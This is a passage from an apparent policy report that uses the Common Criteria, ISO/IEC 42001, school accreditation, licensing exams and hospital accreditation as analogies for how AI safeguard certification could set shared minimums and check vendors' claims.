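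The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with a particular service pack and one further fix, on listed types of hardware. Microsoft's security target added features the NSA's profile did not require, such as support for virtual private networks. It also supplied the list of threats, because the profile had none. Microsoft's *Administering Windows 2000 Security* explains that the company introduced them "to better represent specific threats addressed by Windows 2000". This suggests the product's features helped determine which threats went on the list.

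Windows 2000 did not meet the profile exactly as written. The profile required two ways of selecting security records, one before the system stored them and one afterwards, but Windows offered only the second. The profile also required a check on the underlying machine, which Microsoft's security target left out. Microsoft and its laboratory argued that this check did not apply because the hardware was part of the product under evaluation.

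NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) records that NIAP accepted both departures. It ruled that the profile's authors had meant to let vendors choose either method of selecting records, but could not express this in the standard's format. Both rulings may well have been sensible, and NIAP put them in a database of precedents that could help it treat later vendors the same way. But they show that someone has to interpret even a common standard, and in the dispute over the machine check, the laboratory sided with the vendor that was paying it.

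### How buyers read it

Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the broadest set of "real-world scenarios" yet achieved by any operating system. It quoted a White House adviser, who said the certification gave customers "a higher level of assurance", and a Gartner analyst, who thought such certification should be a top criterion for all software purchases. Microsoft did not mention the assumption that users would be non-hostile.

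Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought buyers would misread the result. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he argued that an assurance level is useless to anyone who does not know which requirements the laboratory tested. In his example, a customer needs software that paints the screen black, but a vendor could sell a program that very reliably paints it red and get a level 4 certificate for it. He translated the NSA's assumptions into advice for Windows users: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail".

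Shapiro overstated his case when he wrote that evaluators at level 4 did not have to examine the software at all. Microsoft described exhaustive testing of its source code, and NIAP recorded that the evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote their own tests where they thought its coverage was thin. They also had access to design details. The evaluation went well beyond paperwork, but it could not make up for weak requirements, because testing more thoroughly against casual misuse reveals little about how the software would withstand determined attackers.

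The names of the levels may have added to the confusion. In the email discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) objected to the NSA describing its profile as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. He called this "grade inflation" by people who worried that vendors would otherwise think good security was impossibly difficult.

Shapiro acknowledged that the NSA's profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better. Buyers could at least compare conforming products, but they could not tell from the comparison whether any of them was safe to connect to the internet.

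### Costs, delays and benefits of the old scheme

Microsoft described its certification as a multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment. A Cisco director quoted by Nextgov (2006) said certification commonly took 10 to 18 months and should ideally take no more than six. At the common pace, an AI model released in April 2026 would get its certificate between February and October 2027, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it.

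GAO found similar problems when it surveyed federal agencies. Of the 18 that had bought certified products, 10 complained that the official list lacked the latest versions, and 7 could not find products they needed. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing. In February 2006 the scheme had 142 products in evaluation, about two years' worth of new applications. It had also lost about ten of the specialists who review laboratories' work, and each replacement needed one to two years of training.

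NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found flaws in nearly every product and led to an average of two or three fixes each. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said certification had improved how they developed products, and 15 of the 18 agencies reported benefits.

But nobody had measured whether certified products were more secure than uncertified ones. NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that laboratories found, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. GAO suggested publishing summary figures that would not reveal any vendor's secrets. An AI certification scheme could collect and publish such figures from the start, before assessors sign agreements that make it difficult.

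In Nextgov's *DOD must fix product security evaluation process, officials say* (2008), a defence official complained that the armed services too often reanalysed products that NIAP had already certified. A common standard saves buyers money only if they trust it enough to skip their own checks.

### Approved profiles and exact conformance

NIAP tightened its rules in stages. From October 2007 it accepted only products that met a US government profile or aimed for at least level 4, according to NIAP (2008). A vendor aiming for level 4 or higher could still write its own requirements, so the approach used for Windows was still allowed, with or without a profile.

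In 2013 NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels. *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, by the hardware vendor Black Box, attributes the change to the difficulty of comparing products whose makers had each chosen their own requirements. *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, also cites cost, describing an "arms race" that made evaluations slower and more expensive because laboratories had to review more and more evidence.

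A vendor now has to claim exact conformance to an approved profile. Its security target must include every mandatory requirement in the profile and may not add requirements from outside it. A profile can still contain optional requirements, or ones that apply only to products with a certain feature. The CCDB, which manages the international standard, issued a trial version of this rule in 2017 and the final version in *CC and CEM addenda* (2021).

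Exact conformance makes certificates much easier to compare, but it also prevents developers from certifying a stricter standard than the profile sets. If an AI profile allowed 10 safeguard failures in 1,000, developer A could not have the laboratory certify its stricter limit of 1 in 1,000. An AI regulator that wanted to reward stricter developers would have to include higher tiers in the profile or let assessors certify extra claims separately.

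Shared profiles also take time to write, and a product without a suitable profile cannot get a US certificate. This is a bigger problem for AI than for firewalls, whose basic functions are well understood. It is biggest for AI risks involving biological weapons, where whoever wrote the profile would have no pass mark they could defend.

### What other states must accept

The countries in the recognition agreement narrowed it in 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), explains that members now recognise certificates based on a collaborative profile if the vendor used the profile strictly as intended. They recognise other certificates only up to level 2.

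| | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for a US certificate | Vendor's security target, with an optional profile | Approved profile, with exact conformance |
| Recognition abroad without a collaborative profile | Up to level 4 | Up to level 2 |
| Countries in the agreement | 22 (2006) | 35 (2025) |
| US laboratories | 10 (2006) | 9 (2025) |

Members have to accept less of each other's work when the requirements are not shared. If a vendor writes its own requirements and earns a level 4 certificate in Germany, for example, other members need to recognise only the parts of the evaluation that belong to level 2. This limit reduces the risk that a vendor will get an easy certificate in one country and use it everywhere, but some vendors may have to go through a second evaluation.

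Even a collaborative profile does not automatically bind every government. In a statement on a planned profile for dedicated security components, NIAP agreed to list products that conformed exactly, but only if NIAP endorsed the finished profile. US agencies must buy from NIAP's list for national security systems, so a product with a certificate that other countries recognise may still be ineligible.

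The European Union's own scheme, EUCC, is based on the same international standards and has applied since February 2025 under Implementing Regulation 2024/482. The regulation lets an applicant define its own security target or use a certified profile, a choice that the United States removed. The regulation, as reproduced by Glama, also defines the target of evaluation as a product "or part thereof", so buyers still have to check which part the laboratory tested.

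EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how rigorously the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. Before EUCC, many European countries already recognised some of each other's certificates at higher levels than the worldwide agreement covers. CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has published procedures for running EUCC alongside that agreement. A European vendor can therefore have a certificate that is rated highly at home but recognised at a lower level abroad, and not appear on the US list.

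### A coverage gap after the reform

Even with shared profiles, vendors could choose what to have tested. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) describes how NIAP certified Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for connecting to an organisation's network from outside. Ivanti marketed it as a virtual private network (VPN), for which an approved profile existed, but chose to have it tested against the profile for network devices, such as routers. The laboratory therefore did not evaluate the feature customers were buying it for.

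NIAP issued the certificate on 23 February 2024, in the middle of a security emergency:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known flaws |
| 15 December 2023 | It completes its evaluation report |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious flaws |
| 19 and 29 January | Two US security agencies, including the NSA, issue emergency directives |
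| 6 February | The laboratory searches again and does limited retesting |
| 8 February | Ivanti discloses a fifth flaw |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies the product |

NIAP officials said they had not known about the fifth flaw. Their procedures did not require a final search for flaws or for government directives against the product, even though the NSA, which runs NIAP, had issued one of those directives. The inspector general's staff told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but the product was still on the list more than fourteen months later. NIAP then removed the version it had certified in February 2024 and kept a newer one, certified in June 2025, on the list.

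The profile mismatch was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPN products on NIAP's list had been tested against a VPN profile and at least one other. The shared standard was working for most vendors, but the exception mattered because attackers used Ivanti's flaws to break into two systems at the government's cybersecurity agency. The DoD Office of Inspector General did not assess whether the reformed scheme was cheaper or faster than the old one, so its findings cannot show whether vendors got either benefit in return for losing their freedom to write requirements.

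NIAP closed the loophole in February 2025. A vendor must now use a profile that includes the product's core functionality. *Understanding policy letter 12 core functionality*, from the testing laboratory atsec, quotes the definition of this term as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". NIAP also agreed to list the tested and untested features of each product by February 2026, so that buyers would not have to search through technical documents.

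AI certifiers would need similar rules. A developer could submit its chatbot for testing and leave out the coding agent version, which writes and runs code by itself and is more useful to a cyberattacker. A rule based on the main marketed purpose would cover that version only if the developer marketed the model mainly as a coding agent. For dangerous abilities, a better rule would require the assessor to test the model in the most capable form available to customers and to list any form left out.

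### Management-system certificates

AI developers already hold certificates that leave even more to the applicant. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. Both are standards for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling a subject.

Under either standard, the organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any on the standard's reference list. That list has 93 controls in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation's system meets the standard and whether the organisation follows the system.

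Applicants can narrow a certificate in two ways. A developer could include the team that runs its public chatbot but exclude the research computers that store its unreleased models. The certificate would be accurate, yet a thief could steal the most dangerous weights without entering any system it covered. The developer could also include the research computers but argue that a certain control was unnecessary there. The auditor could challenge a poor justification, but would be judging it partly by the developer's own risk criteria.

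To judge Anthropic's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a buyer needs its scope and statement of applicability as well as the standard. The scope normally appears on the certificate, but companies often keep the statement confidential.

Several large AI companies have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, its platform for using AI models. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one that year for its 365 Copilot assistant. The Amazon and Microsoft certificates cover named services, so they may not apply to those companies' other products.

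An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks and effects, and reviews its own procedures. This is useful because most developers scored poorly on governance in SaferAI's comparison. But the certificate does not show that a model passed any test of dangerous abilities or that the company's limits are strict enough.

Certification companies sell product testing separately. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the British Standards Institution, which shares its initials with the German office, launched three further AI assessments in October 2026. One tests finished applications built on language models for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and toxicity. Another examines how a company manages the risks of a single product. The article warns that such services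 are not interchangeable, and advises companies to ask what each one assesses and against which requirements.

Developer B could honestly earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without changing its limit of 50 failures in 1,000. It would have to document how it chose the limit, make someone responsible for the limit and review it regularly. If each year's review found that 50 was still acceptable under B's own criteria, B could keep both the limit and the certificate.

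## Accrediting professional schools: uniform criteria, missions and outcomes

An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42001 judges a company partly by criteria the company chose. Accreditors in US higher education do something similar, with much more money at stake. Students can use federal grants and loans only at a college that a recognised accreditor has approved. These grants and loans total more than $100 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026).

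### Judging a college by its mission

Accreditors are private, non-profit bodies, and the colleges they assess pay them membership dues, as WVPE's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) explains. The Education Department decides which accreditors to recognise. Section 496 of the Higher Education Act requires an accreditor to have standards in ten areas, including curricula, teaching staff, finances and student achievement.

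The U.S. Code requires accreditors to assess a college's success in student achievement in relation to its mission, which may include "different standards for different institutions or programs, as established by the ...". Congress added the quoted words in 2008, and the earlier text referred only to the mission. The same section bars the Education Department from prescribing the standards that accreditors use to assess achievement, so the department can refuse to recognise an accreditor that has no such standard but cannot decide how high the standard should be. An accreditor may set a common minimum for all its colleges.

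Suppose College C admits anyone who applies and mainly retrains adults with jobs and children. It aims for 40% of its students to finish and beats that target, with 45% finishing. College D rejects most applicants and misses its own target of 90%, with 85% finishing.

Developers A and B produced the same kind of reversal as colleges C and D. College C's low target may be fair, though, because its students face obstacles that D's do not, and a common completion rate would partly measure whom each college admits. Developer B has no comparable justification, because a weapon that its model helps someone build is just as dangerous whatever B's mission is.

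### Business schools after 1991

Many professional schools also seek approval from a specialised accreditor. A business school's federal aid does not depend on this approval, but applicants and employers may treat it as a sign of quality. The best-known accreditation for business schools comes from AACSB.

Until 1991, AACSB held schools to largely uniform requirements for staffing, curriculum and research. These suited big research universities better than colleges focused on teaching, and in 1988 some teaching-oriented schools founded a rival accreditor, ACBSP. According to AACSB, its members approved a peer review system and standards linked to each school's mission in 1991. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that competition contributed to the change.

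Under the new standards, a school writes a mission statement, and reviewers from other schools judge whether its staff, courses and research serve that mission. A research university might need professors who publish in leading journals, while a regional college could satisfy its reviewers with professors who write teaching cases about local firms. AACSB's 2003 standards described the diversity of missions as "a positive characteristic to be fostered". They kept some common numerical requirements for staff qualifications, but each school set its own goals for what students should learn.

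The number of AACSB-accredited schools grew from nearly 300 in 1991 to more than 1,000 by the mid-2020s. Much of the growth came from outside the United States, so the increase does not show that AACSB lowered its standards.

There is little good evidence on how quality changed. *Mission Orientations and Deans′ Perceptions* (1993) divided the deans of accredited schools into three groups based on the new standards and compared their attitudes in nine areas of business education. It was published too early to measure the reform's effects, and deans' opinions are weak evidence of what students learn.

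Two decades after the change, Everard, Edmonds and St. Pierre (2013), in *The longitudinal effects of the mission-driven focus*, were much more critical. They questioned whether AACSB gives outsiders enough information to tell high-quality programmes from those that do not meet the same standards, and concluded that this puts the value of the AACSB brand in doubt. An employer can infer from the label that a school has qualified staff and a coherent plan, but not which of two accredited schools teaches more finance.

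### Common outcomes for engineers

ABET, which accredits engineering programmes, chose a different mix of common standards and standards that programmes write themselves. For most of the second half of the 20th century, its criteria dictated a programme's curriculum, staffing and facilities. By the 1980s employers were complaining that new engineers had strong technical skills but communicated badly and worked poorly in teams. Many deans said rigid rules about courses and credit hours were holding up reform, and some wanted a different accreditor, as Lattuca, Terenzini and colleagues recount in *The Changing Face of Engineering Education* (2006).

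ABET approved Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000) in 1996, after three workshops with more than 125 participants. It began applying the criteria in 1998 and made them mandatory in 2001, according to *A longitudial study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model* (Peterson, 2024). Relaxing the shared standard thus took nine years, counting from 1992, when deans took their complaints to ABET's leaders.

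EC2000 lists eleven things every graduate should be able to do, from applying mathematics to communicating effectively. Each programme decides how to teach them, publishes its own goals, measures whether students meet them and uses the results to improve. ABET kept standards for teaching staff and facilities.

Suppose one programme expects 90% of its students to score at least 4 out of 5 on a graded presentation, and another expects 70% to score at least 3. Both could meet the communication requirement. The Illinois AI law has much the same structure, in that ten topics are compulsory and each developer sets its own levels.

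Some engineering teachers complained that ABET had only moved its box-ticking from courses to procedures, and that documenting those procedures took more of their time. ABET had meant its list of eleven outcomes as a minimum, but critics observed that programmes tended to copy it word for word, because a programme that added an outcome of its own could lose its accreditation by failing to demonstrate that outcome.

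By 2015, when ABET published *Sustaining the Change*, all of its commissions had adopted outcomes-based criteria. ABET later proposed merging and shortening its list of engineering outcomes. ASEE Prism's *ABET Changes* objected to removing "knowledge of contemporary issues", arguing that it was necessary for understanding problems such as climate change and crumbling infrastructure.

### The Engineering Change study

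ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether EC2000 had worked. Such evaluations are rare. Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues found little systematic research on how accreditation affects programmes and graduates, even though accreditation is central to higher education.

Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein published the results in 2006 as *Engineering Change*, and the minutes of Indiana University Indianapolis' *Program Review and Assessment Committee* (2006) include its executive summary. The researchers drew a stratified random sample from 1,024 programmes in seven engineering fields, then adjusted it to include colleges serving under-represented groups. They ended up with 203 programmes at 40 institutions and surveyed five groups of people in the 2003–04 academic year:

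| Group | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of 1994, before EC2000 | 5,494 | 42% |
| Graduates of 2004, after EC2000 | 4,330 | 34% |
| Teaching staff | 1,243 | 42% |
| Programme chairs | 147 | 72% |
| Employers | 1,622 | Unknown |

They also interviewed 39 of the 40 deans.

Teaching had changed in the direction ABET wanted. At least three-quarters of programme chairs reported more emphasis on communication, teamwork and design, and few programmes had cut back on mathematics and science. Half to two-thirds of the teaching staff said they used more group work, design projects and similar methods. Chairs and teachers disagreed about the cause. 70% of chairs said ABET had at least a moderate influence on the curriculum, compared with 28% of teachers. Most teachers credited themselves. After controlling for other influences, the researchers still found an association, based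 on teachers' reports, between ABET and every type of course change they measured.

Graduates rated their abilities at the time they graduated, from 1 (none) to 5 (high). The researchers combined the eleven outcomes into nine scales and adjusted for differences between the two groups in their students and institutions.

| Ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 |
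| Experimental skills | 3.73 | 3.91 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 |
| Design and problem-solving | 3.67 | 3.89 |
| Communication | 3.74 | 3.97 |
| Group skills | 3.83 | 4.22 |
| Societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 |
| Lifelong learning | 3.40 | 3.49 |

The 2004 graduates rated themselves higher than the 1994 graduates did on all nine scales, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. The gain was largest for societal and global issues, at 0.80 standard deviations, which would put the average 2004 graduate at about the 79th percentile of the 1994 group. It was smallest for mathematics and science, at 0.07. The researchers considered even this small gain important because some teachers had feared that time spent on teamwork and ethics would weaken students' technical foundations.

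The study's main weakness is its reliance on these self-ratings. The researchers cite average correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between self-reports and objective tests, so self-reports account for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation in test scores. The 1994 graduates also had to remember how able they had been a decade earlier. Ten years of work may have taught them how much they had not known, and this could explain some of the difference between them and the 2004 graduates, who had not yet had that experience.

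Employers saw only some of the gains that graduates reported. They noticed modest improvements in teamwork, communication and the ability to learn and adapt, no change in technical skills, and a modest decline in problem-solving. Barely half thought new engineers adequately understood the organisational, cultural and environmental context of their work, and employers thought this understanding had declined somewhat. Yet graduates reported their largest gain on a closely related scale. The two groups answered different questions, but the conflict is a reason to doubt the size of that gain.

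The researchers planned to compare scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, a national test that graduates take towards a professional licence, but could not get permission to use them. Without the scores, the study is good evidence that EC2000 changed how programmes teach, but weaker evidence that it produced better engineers.

### Licensing examinations

Most medical and law graduates must take an exam common to their profession. Doctors with an MD must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise independently. Graduates of foreign medical schools take the same exam, so a licensing board can compare a candidate from Boston with one from Mumbai without studying either school's curriculum. Accreditors also assess medical schools, but the board does not have to rely on them to judge what each candidate knows.

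A common test can have different pass marks. In 2025 the states that used the Uniform Bar Examination, a shared test for lawyers, required between 260 and 270 points out of 400. A candidate with 265 could pass in one state and fail in another, but everyone involved could see that the different pass marks were the reason.

Accreditors can judge schools by their graduates' examination results. In 2019 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, adopted a rule that at least 75% of a school's graduates who take a bar examination must pass one within two years of graduating. This gives applicants a minimum standard they can understand. But a school can raise its pass rate without improving its teaching, by rejecting weaker applicants or dismissing struggling students.

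Examinations also influence what students study. Step 1 of the USMLE used to give a three-digit score, which hospitals relied on when choosing trainees. Students concentrated on the test at the expense of other parts of their education, and in 2022 its sponsors began reporting only a pass or fail. The test still sets a common minimum, but hospitals can no longer use its scores to compare the candidates who pass.

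Most professions lack such a test. Managers do not need a licence, and many engineers work without one, so a national examination would not cover all graduates of business and engineering schools. Even in medicine, a written test cannot show whether a doctor will be careful and honest in practice.

### The case for variety

In the U.S. Code (2011), Congress calls the diversity of institutions and educational missions "one of the key strengths of American higher education". The practical argument for this diversity is that students and employers have different needs. A town may need a cheap evening course in bookkeeping more than another research-oriented business school, and a uniform rule on research or doctorates would make that course harder to offer. Uniform standards can also prevent experiments. A college that wants to teach engineering through projects instead of lectures cannot find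 out whether this works if its accreditor requires lectures.

Uniformity has both helped and harmed American medicine. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner assessed the medical schools of the United States and Canada against a model based on German universities and Johns Hopkins. Many weak schools closed in the following years, which probably protected patients. But five of the seven Black medical schools also closed, at a time when segregation kept most Black students out of other medical schools. The model required laboratories and full-time scientists, which schools that served poor communities could seldom pay for.

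The strongest reply to the argument for variety is that students need a guarantee about results more than about methods. A student who borrows $30,000 for a bookkeeping course does not much care whether the teacher has a doctorate, but does need the course to lead to work. ABET's approach partly meets both concerns, because it specifies the abilities that programmes must teach and lets them experiment with how to teach them. However, it also lets schools decide what level of ability to require, which benefits weak schools most.

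### ACICS and Corinthian Colleges

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mainly accredited for-profit colleges whose mission was to prepare students for jobs. It set its own minimum job placement rates and relied heavily on figures that the colleges supplied.

ACICS accredited many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain. According to ASEE Prism (2016), Corinthian's accreditor certified that the chain was in good standing only months before the Education Department forced all 120 campuses to close. The chain had received billions of dollars in federal student aid without delivering the education it promised.

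Corinthian had also exaggerated its results. In April 2015 the department announced a fine of nearly $30 million over job placement rates at Heald College, one of Corinthian's brands. Heald had paid temporary staffing agencies to hire its graduates and counted some jobs that graduates held before they enrolled. A different accreditor oversaw Heald, so ACICS was not the only accreditor that failed to catch such problems.

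The department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016, restored it in 2018 after a court ordered a new review, and ended it for good in August 2022, more than seven years after Corinthian's collapse. The law allowed the department to act against ACICS for failing to enforce its own standards, but not to replace those standards with stricter ones.

A common minimum alone would not have prevented this. If the government had required every career college to place 70% of its graduates in jobs, Corinthian could have falsely reported that it did. Students needed both a standard that colleges could not choose and someone to check the figures.

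### New federal rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Trump administration revoked a 2022 policy that required colleges to get the Education Department's approval before applying to a new accreditor, according to Diverse's *Department of Education Relaxes Accreditation Change Rules, Raising Quality Concerns*. Antoinette Flores, then an Education Department official, had defended the policy in *Postsecondary Accreditation Cannot Become a Race to the Bottom*, citing a history of "accreditation-shopping" that went back to scandals in the late 1980s. Critics of the revocation warned that colleges would look for lenient accreditors and that differing standards would confuse students and employers.

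The U.S. Department of Education wants more accreditors to compete. In February 2026 it pointed out that it had recognised only four new ones with power over federal aid since 1999. A final rule published on 30 October, which takes effect in July 2027, removes the requirement that an accreditor work for two years before applying for recognition. According to Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026), the rule also forbids the department to assign colleges to accreditors. That rules out the remedy that reduced false reports by pollution auditors in Gujarat.

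When the U.S. Department of Education loosened its rules in 2019, it acknowledged that colleges with poor results might find more lenient accreditors. In August 2026 it reported that fairly few colleges had changed accreditors since then, which gives that fear limited support. But the new rule makes switching easier than it was in 2019, and accreditors that fear losing members could relax their standards even if none leave.

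The October rule also puts more emphasis on results. Accreditors must review student achievement in individual programmes as well as whole colleges, "including minimum expectations". They may use measures such as examination results, completion rates, employment and earnings relative to cost. Duane Morris explains that each accreditor still sets its own thresholds. One could require College C to have a 50% completion rate, and another only 30%.

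Most of the public argument has been about a different part of the rule, on academic freedom and "intellectual diversity". Bob Shireman, a former Education Department official, told WVPE that this part lets the government influence which viewpoints colleges present. The department replied that it would not find an accreditor in breach solely for lacking a formal policy on these matters, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. The dispute illustrates the risk that a government writing common criteria will use them for aims that have little to do with quality.

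The department has also become stricter with some accreditors. On 21 October it barred two large accreditors of career schools from taking on new institutions for a year. Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026) reports that the department had found one in breach of 21 recognition criteria and the other in breach of 17. Schools the two accreditors had already accredited kept their federal aid.

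Congress has created a common minimum that does not depend on accreditors. A 2025 law, which the U.S. Department of Education implemented in *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (Federal Register, 2026), ties a programme's eligibility for federal loans to its graduates' earnings. The median earnings of an undergraduate programme's graduates must at least equal those of working adults aged 25 to 34 who have only a high school diploma. For graduate programmes, the comparison is with people who have only a bachelor's degree. A programme that fails in two of three consecutive years loses access to the loans, according to the department.

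Suppose College C's bookkeeping graduates earn a median of $34,000, while comparable high school graduates earn $36,000. The programme fails, even if it meets its own goals and its accreditor approves of it. The government gets earnings from official records, so C could not inflate them as Heald inflated its job placements.

The test covers about 61,900 programmes. These make up 30% of the total but enrol 79% of students in the federal aid system, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Education Finalizes Earnings Accountability Framework For Title IV Programs* (2026). The test excludes some programmes with very few graduates, whose earnings would be a matter of chance.

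Earnings are a crude measure of education, because a good course for childcare workers could fail if childcare pays badly, while a poor course in a well-paid field could pass. The earnings test is also hard to correct, because changing its core would take an act of Congress or a court order. But it limits how much a college can gain by shopping for an accreditor, since a programme that finds a more lenient one still has to pass the same test.

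## Hospital accreditation: private standards above a federal minimum

US hospitals have worked under a federal minimum with private standards above it for more than fifty years. To treat patients under Medicare, the government health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, a hospital must meet health and safety rules called the conditions of participation. These cover areas such as nursing, infection control, patients' rights and fire safety. A state agency can inspect the hospital against these conditions, or the hospital can pay for inspection by a private accreditor whose own standards meet or exceed them. The government treats accredited hospitals as meeting the federal conditions, which is called deemed status.

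The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees the accreditors. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 3,503 of the 4,272 participating hospitals, or 82%, had deemed status in fiscal year 2021. Four accreditors competed for these hospitals. The largest, the Joint Commission, had 2,922 hospitals, and the second largest, DNV, had 392.

An AI version of this system might set a federal limit of 10 safeguard failures in 1,000, while one certifier allowed only 5 and another allowed the full 10. A developer whose worst model failed 7 times in 1,000 would fail with the first certifier and pass with the second. A buyer who didn't know how the certifiers differed could still infer from either certificate that the model failed at most 10 times in 1,000, if the certifiers tested properly.

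### How CMS approves an accreditor

An accreditor that wants its certificates to count for Medicare must apply to CMS. Its application includes a table, called a crosswalk, that matches its standards to the federal conditions. CMS checks that the standards are at least as strict as those conditions and that the accreditor's inspections, known as surveys, are comparable to state agencies' inspections. It also examines the accreditor's finances, staffing, training and enforcement, and watches its surveyors at work in a hospital.

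CMS invites public comments on the application and has 210 days to decide. Approval lasts up to six years, and the accreditor needs CMS's consent before it changes its standards or survey process. California's SB 813 does not require such consent.

CMS approved 53 new and renewed programmes between fiscal years 2011 and 2021 and denied none. Applicants withdrew or failed to complete another 12 applications, some of which CMS might otherwise have refused, so the lack of denials does not prove that the review is a formality. The Joint Commission's hospital programme had a special legal status that exempted it from approval until July 2010.

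The consent rule protects the federal minimum but slows changes to it. In May 2020 CMS published new requirements on sharing electronic health data. Accreditors did not have to submit matching standards until the following fiscal year, and CMS then had to review each programme's standards. An AI regulator that raised its minimum after a new cyber test would face the same delay unless the new minimum applied to certifiers' clients immediately.

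### How often accreditors miss serious faults

CMS has tested accreditors by having state surveyors reinspect a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's survey. The state surveyors, who do not know what the accreditor found, look for "condition-level" deficiencies, which are serious enough to endanger patients or limit a hospital's capacity to give adequate care. If the accreditor reported nothing comparable, CMS counts the deficiency as missed. The disparity rate is the share of repeat surveys that found at least one missed deficiency.

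The table gives the results for fiscal year 2019, the last full year of these checks. The final column divides the number of surveys with a missed fault by the number of facilities where the state found a serious fault. This calculation is not part of CMS's method.

| Type of facility | Repeat surveys | State found a serious fault | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, where the state found a fault |
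|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural ("critical access") hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors missed something serious at seven out of every eight facilities with serious faults, among both hospitals and home health agencies. They seem about five times as reliable with home health agencies when judged by the disparity rate, because state surveyors found serious faults in nearly half of the hospitals but only a tenth of the home health agencies, which treat patients at home and have no buildings to inspect.

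Many of the missed faults involve buildings. Accreditors most often overlooked problems with fire and smoke barriers, sprinklers, exits, electrical systems and hazardous areas. But in 2019 the Joint Commission missed a serious fault unrelated to the building in 31% of its hospital surveys, and a serious building fault in 23%.

If state surveyors find a serious fault, CMS suspends the hospital's deemed status and puts it under state supervision until it complies. A hospital that takes too long can lose its Medicare payments. This process restores the federal minimum at the hospitals CMS samples, but in 2019 CMS sampled only about 7% of accreditors' hospital surveys.

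### Objections to the disparity rate

Accreditors have good reasons to object to this measure, and CMS acknowledges several of them. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, an accreditor that finds four serious faults out of five gets the same result as one that finds none. In early fiscal 2020 the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100% for psychiatric hospitals, although at all five hospitals in the sample it had reported some of the same problems as the state. Conditions can also change in the weeks between the accreditor's visit and the state's.

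Small samples make comparisons between accreditors unreliable. DNV advertised that it had by far the lowest disparity rate in fiscal 2018. Two years later its rate was 67%, compared with 38% for the Joint Commission. But DNV's figure came from only nine surveys, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 93%.

The calculation also assumes that the state surveyors are right. If two equally careful teams inspected the same large hospital, each would probably find something the other missed. CMS could measure this by sending two state teams to some hospitals, one right after the other. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 42% is due to poor work by accreditors.

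In another respect, the measure overstates accreditors' performance, because CMS gives them credit for reporting a comparable fault even if they classed it as minor. An accreditor could therefore notice a dangerous problem, play it down and still match the state's findings. CMS has found in its reviews that accreditors sometimes class faults as less serious than their surveyors' notes justify.

None of the objections fully explains the result. CMS says disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since 2000. It also used to score accreditors on administrative tasks, such as sending complete letters on time, and they generally scored above 90%. CMS dropped those measures in 2020, conceding that they did not assess how well accreditors detected violations.

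CMS suspended the repeat surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and has not resumed them in their old form. Instead, it has revived a pilot scheme in which government observers accompany the accreditor's team and score its work. Both groups see the hospital on the same day, which removes the problem of timing. But surveyors may be more thorough when they know someone is watching, so the new scores could look better than the old ones even if ordinary surveys have not improved.

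### Patient outcomes

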